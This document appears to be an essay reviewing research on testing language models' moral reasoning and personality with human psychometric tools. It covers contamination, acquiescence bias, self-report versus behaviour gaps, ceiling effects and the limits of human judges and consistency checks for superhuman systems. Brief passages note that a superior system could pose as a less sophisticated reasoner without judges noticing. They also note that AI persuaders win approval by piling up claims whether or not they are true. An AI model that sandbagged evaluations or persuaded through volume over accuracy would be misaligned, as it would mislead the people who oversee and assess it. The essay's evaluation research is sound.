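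The models' training data might also have included the test questions or discussions of them, which researchers call *contamination*. A model may then be remembering rather than reasoning. The Heinz dilemma is an obvious candidate. Tanmay and colleagues wrote their four new dilemmas partly to rule this out, and comparing scores on the old and new dilemmas provides a rough check. GPT-4 averaged 55.6 on the five old dilemmas and 55.8 on the four new ones. Chance is somewhat higher on the new ones, so GPT-4's lead over chance shrank from about 27 points to 22. Remembering particular questions can therefore account for only a small part of its score.

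Remembering the theory could explain more of a model's score. Kohlberg's stages appear in many psychology textbooks, and a model that has learned them could recognise a stage 6 statement even in an unpublished dilemma. Rest's reason for keeping the statements sketchy holds for a dentistry student, but not for a system whose training may have included the literature on the test.

### Cases that do not point out what matters

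The writer of a dilemma like Heinz's has already done much of the moral reasoning by showing the reader what matters. The story leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather, uses a loaded word ("steal"), and ends with a choice between two acts.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether models do as well without this help. They gave every test-taker the same five tasks: pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, assign them weights that add up to 100, explain why each one matters, reach an overall judgment, and name any missing information that would help.

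In their first experiment, six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3) and members of the public responded to 12 short scenarios from published datasets. Then 590 other people assessed the answers in pairs, choosing the better one on each task. The researchers used these choices to estimate how strongly assessors preferred each model's answers to the human ones.

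Four models beat the human answers at picking out the relevant features. GPT-4o did best, with an estimated win rate of about 58% against the human answers. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks.

The second experiment drew on an unpublished collection of everyday stories. GPT-4o rewrote 30 of them to remove morally loaded language and hide the relevant features among irrelevant details, and a moral philosopher chose the best 12. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, winning an estimated 41% of comparisons. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting the features. No model did significantly worse at giving reasons or drawing a conclusion, and Gemini did better than the public at spotting missing information.

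Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard vignettes may make models look more competent than they are. Their results support this, but the new vignettes were unpublished as well as untidy, so some of the drop in performance could reflect unfamiliar material rather than difficulty noticing what matters. A better-controlled design would also include unpublished vignettes that do point out the moral features.

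For each vignette, the researchers used each model's first answer but chose the best of several human answers, preferring those with the fullest and most persuasive justifications. "Worse than humans" therefore means worse than a good human answer. Three of the six models still did comparably well, and newer models have since replaced all six.

The second experiment also included professional philosophers, whose answers did no better than the public's on any task. Philosophical training may add little in everyday dilemmas, or the assessors, who were also members of the public, may not have recognized what it added.

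### What 69 evaluations measured

Most tests of AI ethics use tidy cases. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. In 66 of them (96%), the set of cases stayed fixed throughout the evaluation. By their assessment, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information and had them pick out what mattered. They complain that researchers do 99% of the work for the model and then test it on the last 1%.

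A static set of test questions is easy to reuse and makes results easy to compare, but once researchers publish it, later models may train on it. It also gives the test-taker little chance to ask questions before answering. Someone who wants advice about an elderly parent's care rarely mentions everything relevant, and a good adviser would ask for the missing details. Only 3 papers (4%) tested whether models could tell that they needed more information.

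In 52 papers (75%), the researchers compared models' judgments with a reference standard, such as a vote among paid online workers or the opinion of experts. Kilov and colleagues illustrate the problem with this using an example from mathematics. Many people believe that dividing a number always makes it smaller, so a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat that mistake, and we wouldn't call it good at mathematics. Snoswell and colleagues add that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems, so a majority vote may not even be a good approximation of the right answer.

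Fewer papers used measures that do not depend on a reference answer. Of the 69 papers, 28 (41%) checked whether a model's judgments were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions, and 27 (39%) assessed the quality of its reasoning. Nearly all of those 27 relied on human assessors. None of the 69 tested whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that produced its verdict.

These counts show how often each method is used, and a common method can still be a good one. But a high score on a typical evaluation from this period mostly shows that a model can match human verdicts on cases that humans have already simplified. That is evidence of moral performance in a narrow setting, and much weaker evidence of moral competence.

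### Why the same score can mean different things

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that better cases would not solve the problem. They compare giving a human psychological test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot was dead.

Behind a psychological test there is usually a model of how the trait produces the answers. For a single item, it is

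X = a + λξ + ε

Here X is the answer, perhaps a rating from 1 to 5, and ξ is the test-taker's true level of the trait, which nobody can observe. The constant a is the expected answer from someone whose trait level is zero. The *loading*, λ, is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, and ε is random noise. Test makers estimate a and λ from many people's answers and use these estimates to interpret scores.

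To compare two groups, researchers need the test to work in the same way for both. This property is *measurement invariance*. In formal terms, for every trait level y and every group g,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of answers, or how likely each answer is. The left side is the distribution among members of group g whose trait level is y, and the right side is the distribution among everyone at that level. The condition holds if, once we know a test-taker's trait level, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their answers.

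When the loadings differ, scores can't be compared directly between people and models. Suppose, for illustration, that a test measures moral competence on a scale from 0 to 10. For people, the intercept a is 0 and the loading λ is 1, so someone with a competence of 6 scores 6 on average. For language models, a is 4 and λ is only 0.2, perhaps because training has taught nearly all of them to sound principled. A model that scores 5.5 then has a competence of 7.5, since 4 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 5.5, so it is more competent than the person despite its lower score. An extra point on the test also corresponds to one unit of competence among people but five among models. If λ were 0 for models, their scores would contain no information about competence.

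Since nobody can observe ξ, researchers usually fit the equation to each group's answers separately and compare the estimates. If the differences are too large to be due to chance, they reject strict invariance, though weaker forms may still hold. For example, if the loadings are equal but the constants are not, a one-point difference between two people means the same as a one-point difference between two models, but a person's score still can't be compared with a model's.

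The condition also assumes that both groups have the trait. Sühr and colleagues say that we cannot prove language models lack a personality, but that we can investigate whether the theory behind a personality test explains models' answers as well as it explains people's. The same applies to moral competence. Tanmay and colleagues compared GPT-4 with graduate students on the DIT, assuming without testing that it works the same way for both.

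### Agreeing with the question and with its opposite

Many personality questionnaires ask about the same trait in opposite directions, which gives a direct way to see what drives a test-taker's answers. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a *forward-worded* item and "I keep my cool" is a *reverse-worded* one. Anxious people tend to agree with the first and disagree with the second, while calm people do the opposite, so across many people, ratings on the two kinds of item are negatively correlated. Someone who agrees with everything, however, rates both kinds highly.

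Psychologists call the tendency to agree regardless of content *acquiescence*. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of the effect in human surveys.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found a much bigger problem in language models. They gave 56 models 29 tests of personality and attitudes to risk, including questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Five of the tests measure the main dimensions of personality with a fairly even mix of forward and reverse items. On these five, the correlation between the two kinds of item ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in a sample of 20,993 people, but from +0.61 to +0.81 in the models. Models that rated "I worry about things" higher also tended to rate "I keep my cool" higher.

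The researchers estimate the trait and the bias separately. If a model averages 4.5 out of 5 on the forward items for neuroticism and 3.5 on the reverse items, half the difference between the two averages is 0.5. Adding this to the scale's midpoint of 3 gives an estimated trait of 3.5, slightly on the anxious side. The average of all the ratings is 4, one point above the midpoint, so the estimated bias is +1, a strong pull towards the top of the scale. An examiner using only the forward items would have reported a very anxious model, while the reverse items alone, which are scored backwards, would have given 2.5 and made the model seem calm.

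By this method, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models on the five personality dimensions, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Some models tended toward the top of the scale and others toward the bottom, so an eagerness to please users doesn't easily explain the bias.

Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every personality question, but the correlations stayed positive when those five were excluded. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, had less bias than the others on average, though still more than a typical person. Among the open models, size made little difference.

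Bias can also make a bad test look reliable. Test-makers usually take correlated answers to different items as a good sign, because a shared trait should produce them. But a habit of choosing high numbers also produces them if all the items are scored in the same direction. Across the 29 instruments, the models looked less consistent as the share of reverse items rose, with a correlation of −0.95. They looked very consistent on tests with few or no reverse items, but their consistency fell to roughly zero on balanced tests, where people remained fairly consistent.

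Balanced tests can also mislead. A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages on such scales are often near the midpoint too (between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample). A researcher who compared only the averages could conclude that this model had a normal human personality.

Meyer and colleagues studied personality and risk, and leave open whether the result extends to other domains. Some of the moral tests should resist this bias. The DIT's P-score uses rankings, so rating every statement highly doesn't raise it. Lind's C-score depends only on how the 24 ratings differ from the test-taker's own average, so adding 1 to every rating leaves it unchanged unless some are already at the top of the scale. A questionnaire that only asks how far one agrees with a series of moral statements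 lacks this protection. Neither the P-score nor the C-score stops a model from favouring certain positions in a list, as GPT-3 did, which is why shuffling the statements matters.

### Do the answers predict behaviour?

A test might still be useful despite all these objections if its scores predicted what a model would do. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) checked this for 17 models in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* They paired each of three established questionnaires with a task that people might actually give a model.

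For sexism, the researchers asked models to write reference letters for men and women and counted gender-stereotyped words. For racism, they asked for advice on where to live in American cities, changing only the user's race, and checked whether models recommended better-off neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users. For morality, they used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight someone gives to care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. They compared the models' scores on it with the advice the models gave on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance.

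None of the three questionnaires predicted behaviour in its matching task. For sexism and racism, some correlations were negative, meaning that models whose answers looked less prejudiced tended to show more bias in the letters or recommendations. Developers may have trained their models to reject openly prejudiced statements without changing the word choices and associations that affect a reference letter. That would explain why the scores did not predict behaviour, but not why some correlations were negative.

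Earlier checks in the same study had gone better. The models' answers mostly stayed the same when the wording changed slightly, though not when the answer options were reversed, and the questionnaires correlated with each other as theory predicts. Those checks alone would have suggested that the tests worked. However, the study measured behaviour with only one task per trait, which is a narrow sample, and people's scores on tests such as the DIT do not always match their conduct either.

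Perhaps the questionnaires failed because they were built for people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026), an independent researcher, tried to find out by building one for language models. He wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing too readily and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He gave each item to 25 models 30 times.

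The answers fell into five groups, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The instrument was excellent by the usual internal standards. The items in each group were strongly correlated, and the same five groups emerged when he split the data in half.

He then collected 2,500 replies from the models to ordinary user requests. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of these on the same five traits, and three language models rated all of them. The human and AI ratings agreed moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.51, so the replies differed visibly between models. But the models' own questionnaire answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored as far less guarded than average on the questionnaire, but people rated its replies as slightly more guarded.

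Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but even that could be due to chance. The sample had only 25 models, so the correlation for each trait is very uncertain. The average correlation is more precise, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.18, so a strong overall relationship is unlikely.

On responsiveness, the questionnaire answers correlated at 0.53 with the AI ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings of the same models. This should worry anyone who wants AI systems to do the marking, because a researcher who used only AI judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked. Contreras treats the difference as suggestive because the statistical evidence for it is weak.

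### Should AI systems have tests of their own?

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests to attribute human traits to AI systems, and to build tests specifically for AI. They argue that because human tests are calibrated on people, their factor loadings may not hold for models. They also argue that the traits come from theories about creatures with bodies and social lives, so they may not be the right way to describe a language model. They propose defining traits that make sense for AI systems, writing items for them, calibrating those items on AI systems, and checking that the scores predict something. Some of these traits may overlap with human ones.

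Defenders of the human tests can reply that requiring strict invariance sets the bar too high. Strict invariance often fails between human groups too, for instance when psychologists translate a questionnaire for use in another country. They usually keep the questionnaire, but may drop the items that work differently or compare people only within each country. A test can also predict behaviour without measuring any human trait. Car insurers, for example, use a driver's age to predict accidents without having to assume that age measures carefulness.

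Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, provide some support for this more modest use. They gave 20 models pairs of defensible options that reflect different cultural values, with no right answer. Models' scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale when the researchers changed incidental features of the task, but the models stayed in much the same order across different roles and topics. The order also held in Russian and with a different amount of randomness in the output, which the researchers tested on 11 of the models. So a score that means little by itself might still be good enough for comparing models. But a stable order is not yet evidence of a value orientation, because a stable response bias can also keep models in order, and Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias is fairly stable.

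The reply is right that invariance is not all or nothing and that predicting behaviour could be enough, but the evidence so far is weak. A positive correlation between answers to items with opposite meanings is a much more basic failure than a slightly different factor loading in another country. Jung and Contreras also looked for evidence that the tests predict behaviour and mostly did not find it.

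However, both compared behaviour with questionnaires about attitudes or habits. The five tasks that Kilov and colleagues set are more like an exam. A model that misses the morally relevant feature of a story has failed at something a moral adviser has to do, and the failure matters whether or not the model has a trait called moral sensitivity. Success is harder to interpret because the next case may be messier than the test. Snoswell and colleagues also stress that a model's understanding of moral concepts does not predict whether it will act on them.

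The results also weaken part of the case for AI-specific tests. Contreras did much of what Sühr and colleagues recommend. His items described the behaviour of language models and he calibrated them on language models, but the scores still barely tracked what the models did. His results support the proposal's last step, checking scores against behaviour, much more strongly than they support the idea that replacing the human traits with new ones will fix the problem.

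An AI-specific test also needs to be calibrated on a population of AI systems, and researchers have not settled what that population should be. Meyer and colleagues counted two sizes of the same Llama model as two respondents, even though the two are closely related. Jung and colleagues avoided some standard statistical checks because it is unclear how to assemble a proper sample of models. Researchers today have several thousand models to choose from, but the first superintelligent system would have no peers. Its examiners would have to interpret its score using loadings estimated from weaker systems, and those loadings might not hold for it.

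## What breaks when the test-taker reasons better than the test's authors and judges?

Even a moral test with none of these faults, one that worked the same way for people and language models, would fail for a test-taker who reasoned much better than the people who wrote and marked it. Nobody has shown that any AI system reasons that much better than its testers, so the evidence comes from statistics and from studies of people, who also differ in how well they reason.

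### The items run out

We learn about test-takers mostly from questions they might get wrong. A spelling test for seven-year-olds won't show which of two novelists spells better, because both will get full marks. A test has a *ceiling effect* when it can't distinguish between test-takers whose ability exceeds its hardest questions. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, warns that two AI systems that both score 99% may still differ in capability for this reason.

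*Item response theory*, a statistical theory that many exam designers use, shows how quickly the problem grows as ability rises. It places test-takers and items on a single scale. In a common version, the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The *discrimination*, a, is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises as ability passes difficulty. By convention, the average person has an ability of 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. Someone whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If a is 1.5, someone two units above the difficulty has a 95% chance.

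An item's *information*, or how much we learn from it about a person's ability, is a²P(1 − P). This is greatest when P is 0.5 and approaches zero as P approaches 1, because we learn almost nothing when people do what we were already sure they could do. The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the items' total information.

A test of 50 items, each with discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 3, would be very hard for people. The average person would get each item right only about 1% of the time. For a test-taker at ability 3, each item provides 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5625 units of information. All 50 provide 28.1 units, so the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√28.1, or about 0.19.

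| Ability | Chance on each item | Expected score out of 50 | Total information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 25 | 28.1 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 95.3% | 47.6 | 5.1 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 99.94% | 49.97 | 0.06 | 4.0 |

A standard error of 4.0 is too large to be useful on a scale where nearly all humans fall between −3 and 3. A system at ability 8 would get all 50 items right about 97% of the time, and a system at 12 would do so practically every time. Examiners who saw a perfect score could infer that the system's ability was probably above 5, because a test-taker at 5 gets everything right only about 9% of the time, but they could not put an upper limit on it.

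Making the test longer hardly helps. Examiners would need about 22,600 items of the same kind to get the standard error at ability 8 back down to 0.19, and the system would make about a dozen mistakes on them. If 1 in 100 answers in the scoring key were wrong, those errors would outnumber the system's real mistakes by about 18 to 1.

In principle, harder items would help a great deal. Fifty items of difficulty 8 would measure the system as precisely as the original 50 measure someone at ability 3. In some fields, such items are easy to make. Burden's running example is a maze. Examiners can report the largest maze a system reliably solves, a computer can always generate a bigger one, and anyone can check a proposed route by following it.

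The best human ethicists can't write an answer key for a moral question that is too hard for them. They could write keys for slightly harder questions by working together and taking more time. A panel might spend five years agreeing on an answer that no member could have reached in an hour, and examiners could then give a system an hour to answer the same question. But if a question is too hard for the panel as well, the examiners have no key to mark the system's answer against.

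Test designers would also struggle to find out how hard the new items were. They estimate an item's difficulty from how people of different abilities do on it. Only about 1 person in 740 has an ability of 3 or more, and someone at 3 would answer an item of difficulty 8 correctly about once in 1,800 attempts. Human data could therefore show that the item was very hard but not whether its difficulty was 8 or 12. Even difficulties that hold for people may not hold for AI systems. Burden asks what we should make of a chess computer that can beat the world champion but loses to an amateur.

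Most of the moral tests don't mark answers as right or wrong, so this formula doesn't apply to them directly, but they have ceilings too. A test-taker who always ranks the principled statements highest gets the maximum P-score on the DIT, and better reasoning can't raise it. Most people get a C-score far below the maximum of 100 on Lind's test, but a test-taker can reach 100 by giving every argument of the same type the same rating, and different ratings to different types. A short computer program could do that if it were given each argument's type.

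### The scoring key runs out

Kohlberg ran into a similar limit with human test-takers. His sixth and highest stage came largely from philosophy. Crain (1985) explains in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* that Kohlberg followed Kant and Rawls in thinking that justice requires treating everyone's claims impartially. A stage 6 reasoner would consider the Heinz dilemma as if they didn't know whether they would be Heinz, his wife or the druggist. Even the druggist would then put life before property, because he might turn out to be the dying wife.

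Kohlberg scored some people at stage 6 for years, but by the early 1980s he had stopped. He and other researchers were not finding people who consistently reasoned at that stage. He had also concluded that his dilemmas didn't separate stage 6 from stage 5. He believed stage 6 involved a clearer and broader grasp of universal principles, but that the interview didn't bring it out. So he removed the stage from the scoring manual, called it a "theoretical stage", and scored all post-conventional answers as stage 5. Crain describes the removal as temporary.

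A scorer using the revised manual would have recorded a real stage 6 reasoner as a stage 5, because the interview can't tell the two stages apart. The shortage of stage 6 cases is therefore weak evidence that hardly anyone reasons at stage 6, or that the stage doesn't exist.

A different dilemma might have distinguished stage 5 from stage 6 better. According to Crain, the two stages should differ over civil disobedience. A stage 5 reasoner is committed to changing laws by democratic means and hesitates to break them unless an individual right is clearly at stake. Martin Luther King, one of Kohlberg's models for stage 6, argued that people have an obligation to disobey unjust laws. An interviewer could ask about an unjust law and look for King's argument. This is possible only because Kohlberg had already described a stage 6 answer, and nobody could supply such a description for reasoning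 better than any human's.

A superior test-taker loses some credit when the scoring key is missing a category. A mistaken key can do more damage, because the test-taker loses marks for being right. In the dilemma about Timmy, the software engineer who must choose between his friend's wedding and a dangerous bug, one consideration is whether his employer will fire him. Kohlberg's scheme puts fear of punishment at the bottom. But a perceptive test-taker might rank this consideration first because Timmy is the only person able to protect the customers, and if he were fired, nobody could. That ranking would earn no points, just as it would if the test-taker cared only about Timmy's salary.

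A few such cases can change how systems rank on the 50-item test. Suppose the key is wrong on three items, and a system at ability 8 gives the better answer to all three. It would probably score 47, which corresponds to an ability of about 4.8. A system at ability 5 that shared the authors' mistakes would score 47.6 on average, slightly higher than the better system.

Examiners can avoid some of these errors by asking for reasons, as Kohlberg did, but then they have to recognise the reasons. Crain points out that children at stage 1 and adults at stage 4 may both object that stealing is against the law. The children can add little except that Heinz might go to jail, while the adults can explain what would happen to a society in which people broke laws whenever they felt justified. Similarly, people at stage 4 and stage 5 may both appeal to a right to life, but at stage 4 they base it on an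 authority such as the Bible. Scorers can tell these answers apart because they understand both. A scorer who had never thought about why societies need laws might mistake the adult's answer for a longer version of the child's.

The same difficulty affects the DIT's lofty but meaningless statements. Rest's group knew these statements were meaningless because they had written them that way. If an AI system made a lofty statement that no judge could understand, the judges would not know whether it was meaningless or beyond them. They could ask the system to explain it, but they might not understand the explanation either.

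The reverse mistake is also possible, though harder to imagine. A superior reasoner might find a real consideration in a sentence that Rest's group thought was nonsense. If it ranked such sentences first in three of the five dilemmas on the 1999 version, they would total 12 points, enough to void its answer sheet.

### The judges run out

Without an answer key, examiners might ask people to read the system's reasoning and judge its quality. Kohlberg's followers studied something similar, because people at one moral stage often hear arguments from another. Nisan and Koriat (1989) cite an experiment by Rest, Turiel and Kohlberg (1969) to support the idea that people rank moral arguments in roughly the order Kohlberg did. Rest published a further study of this ordering in 1973.

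*Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001) summarizes the general pattern from such experiments. People tended to prefer reasoning from stages above their own and to reject reasoning from stages below. But they could accurately paraphrase arguments from at most one stage above their own. Beyond that, a paraphrase might lose the argument's point. For example, someone at stage 3 might restate "her right to live outweighs a right of property" as "a loving husband would save her".

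So people seem to prefer some arguments that they can't restate. Perhaps they sense that an argument is better before they fully understand it, which would help anyone who needs humans to judge a superior system. Or perhaps difficult language impresses them. Walker, de Vries and Bichard (1984) controlled for the difficulty of the language and still found that people's understanding and preferences followed the order of the stages, so language is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

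Boom and colleagues tested how well people can put the arguments in order. They took nine statements for each dilemma from Kohlberg's scoring manual, running from stage 1 to stage 5 with the in-between stages included, and made them roughly equal in length. Then 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high-school pupils sorted the statements from the most simplistic to the wisest, whether or not they agreed with the decision. (The researchers didn't ask the Dutch students which statement was most moral, because the Dutch word suggests old-fashioned rules.)

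On average, people put the stages in the order Kohlberg proposed. They agreed closely about the low-stage statements and much less about the high-stage ones. Where agreement broke down depended on how developed the group's own moral reasoning was. Boom and colleagues conclude that people can easily order statements from stages below their own but have difficulty ordering those above it. If the same holds when people judge AI systems, they might recognise that two systems both reason better than humans do but have no reliable way to tell which is better.

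These experiments support only a cautious inference. They presuppose Kohlberg's stages, which many psychologists reject, and students who sort statements in his order may have learned the same ideas about sophisticated argument as he did. An earlier study using DIT ratings found a similar limit on judging higher stages, but Boom and colleagues acknowledge that the effects were not strong and that nobody else had replicated them.

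The researchers also understood the highest stage in their own experiments. They could tell an accurate paraphrase from a distorted one, and they knew the intended order of the statements. Nobody would be in that position with a superintelligent system. The judges and everyone who checked their work might misunderstand an argument in the same way.

Judges also need to know whether a test-taker reasons in the way its answers suggest. Nicholas Emler and colleagues, who argued that the DIT measures liberalism, had students take it again in the role of someone with different politics. Right-wing and moderate students got higher scores when they answered as a radical would. They could evidently identify the high-scoring statements but had not chosen them when answering for themselves. This fits Emler's view that the test reflects political identity, and it shows that a score can change while a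 person's competence stays the same.

Playing a less sophisticated reasoner should be even easier, because people can easily sort arguments below their own stage. A superintelligent system could presumably answer as a person at any of Kohlberg's stages would, and human judges would be unlikely to notice from the answers alone.

### Why approval is a poor measure

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's moral reasoning with that of humans. In 2023, the researchers collected short explanations of why ten actions were or were not wrong. Some of the actions were clearly immoral, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each action, the researchers paired one of the best explanations by 68 students in an introductory philosophy course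 with GPT-4's first answer. Then 286 American adults compared the two without knowing that an AI system had written one of them.

GPT-4 did better on most measures. On average, participants agreed with it in about two more of the ten pairs than with the student. They also rated whoever wrote its responses as more intelligent, trustworthy and virtuous, but not more compassionate.

It is hard to say how much of GPT-4's high ratings was due to its reasoning. Its explanations were about a quarter longer, and when participants learned that one explanation in each pair came from a computer, 80% identified it more than half the time. Most said the explanations differed in word choice and length. A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the high ratings to style. Aharoni and colleagues accept that style and content may be difficult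 to separate.

Introductory philosophy students are also a fairly low bar. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) set a higher one in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, where they compared GPT-4 with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in The New York Times. They used 20 dilemmas that appeared after GPT-4's release, so the model couldn't have learned Appiah's answers in training. They also showed it one of his earlier replies so that its advice would sound like his.

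Participants who didn't know who wrote each answer found GPT-4's more useful in 57% of choices. The preference was strongest among people recruited online (59.6%) and weakest among MBA students (51.3%). Academics and clergy with expertise in ethics chose GPT-4's answer 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

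In a second experiment, the researchers told only some participants which answer came from AI. The human's advice was favoured in 46.3% of choices when the source was hidden and 53.2% when it was revealed. The answers were the same in both cases, so participants' approval depended partly on knowing the source.

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with a later model, GPT-4o. They found that Americans rated its advice "slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful, and correct" than The Ethicist's (quoted in Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, *Crocodile Tears*). Meincke and colleagues caution that some of the columns may have appeared before GPT-4o's training cutoff.

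In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to letting crowds decide such contests. An evaluator who reads quickly might reject an answer that Appiah had considered at length, and Marcus sees no reason to trust the average evaluator's view over Appiah's. His objection would apply even more strongly to a superhuman adviser, because people might need much longer to appreciate its answers. So low ratings wouldn't show that the adviser was wrong.

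Terwiesch raises the opposite worry in the same article, that a persuasive adviser can convince people its ethical advice is good whether or not it is. When he said this in 2024, it was unclear how persuasive AI systems were compared with skilled humans, but there is now much better evidence.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy position before and after a text conversation with a human or AI persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, had paid time for research and could win up to £1,000. AI systems still shifted people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters returned after about eight hours of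 coaching with the AI that had beaten them, but they did not improve significantly. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a non-political control conversation, talking to an AI system increased the average donation by about 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser by about 7p.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They used about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a system to human speed and message length, it used about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well.

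Participants had little idea which persuaders were giving them false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If judges marked moral reasoning by how informative or convincing they found it, a system could gain marks by making more claims, whether or not they were true.

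The experiments don't show that expert judges would be equally easy to persuade. The debaters were trying to persuade ordinary online participants, who had no duty to assess the arguments. AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Time made a larger difference than knowledge. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A judge who waited before giving a mark might be less swayed, but the mark would not necessarily be more accurate.

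### When is judging easier than producing?

Judges may still be able to assess a system that reasons somewhat better than they do, because people can often judge things they couldn't have produced. Most readers can tell a good novel from a bad one without being able to write a novel themselves, and the DIT relies on people recognising considerations they might not think of in an interview.

The reply is most convincing for arguments that people could not have found but can appreciate once someone explains them. Judges could check that they understand such an argument, and don't just enjoy it, by trying to explain it to a colleague who hasn't heard it or to work out what it implies for a new case.

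It is only partly right about very long arguments, where each step may be easy to judge but there are too many of them. The AI systems in the persuasion experiments made their 37 claims in conversations that typically lasted about 14 minutes, which is too short for anyone to check them all properly. Judges can slow the system down or check a sample, but a system can produce steps much faster than people can read them, so judging the whole argument may take far more human effort than producing it.

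Judges can't check an argument that they can't follow even after an explanation. A route through a maze is easy to check because the checker can follow it without knowing how anyone found it. Ethics has no comparable procedure for checking a whole verdict. Judges have to weigh the considerations themselves to decide whether the system weighed them correctly, and they are worse at this than the system. They may still catch particular faults, such as a false statement about what a drug does, and other AI systems might help them catch more.

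The reply also fails when an argument depends on a concept people lack, because judges couldn't distinguish the argument from one of the DIT's meaningless statements. If judges understand the system's values but find them repugnant, the reply holds for the argument's logic but not for its premises.

Even when judges can recognise a better argument, they may be unable to say how much better it is. A ten-year-old can understand a chess club champion's explanation of why her favourite opening is a mistake, but a grandmaster's explanation might seem equally good to her. She would need to watch the two play each other to find out who was stronger.

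## Can consistency checks expose errors when nobody knows the right answer?

A *consistency check* tests whether answers to related questions fit together, so it can expose errors even when the examiner doesn't know which answers are right. For example, a child who can't follow a grandmaster's explanation can still notice if he calls the same position winning on Monday and lost on Tuesday. She knows at least one verdict is wrong, even though she can't tell which.

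Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general method. Examiners look for questions that stand in some relation P, where P guarantees that the true answers stand in some relation Q. A system f is consistent if, for all such questions,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Suppose we ask a system how likely Argentina is to win the World Cup and how likely it is to get through the group stage. A team can't win without getting through the group stage, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. A system that answers 50% and 40% has made a mistake, but we can't tell from the two numbers which forecast is off. A system could also pass every check of this kind and still give wrong answers.

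Examiners must be able to verify P and Q themselves, but they don't have to follow the system's reasoning. This makes the method attractive for ethical arguments that nobody can follow.

### Contradictions in superhuman chess engines

Chess was the only area where Fluri and colleagues could try the method on a clearly superhuman system. They used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). People can see from its results that it plays well, but usually can't tell whether a particular rating is correct.

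The rules of chess guarantee that some positions are equivalent. If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change either player's chances. If White and Black swap positions and the turn switches too, the player to move should have the same chances as before. If a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change who is expected to win. The same is nearly true when Leela plays its recommended move, because its rating of the position already assumes the best play.

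| Check | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
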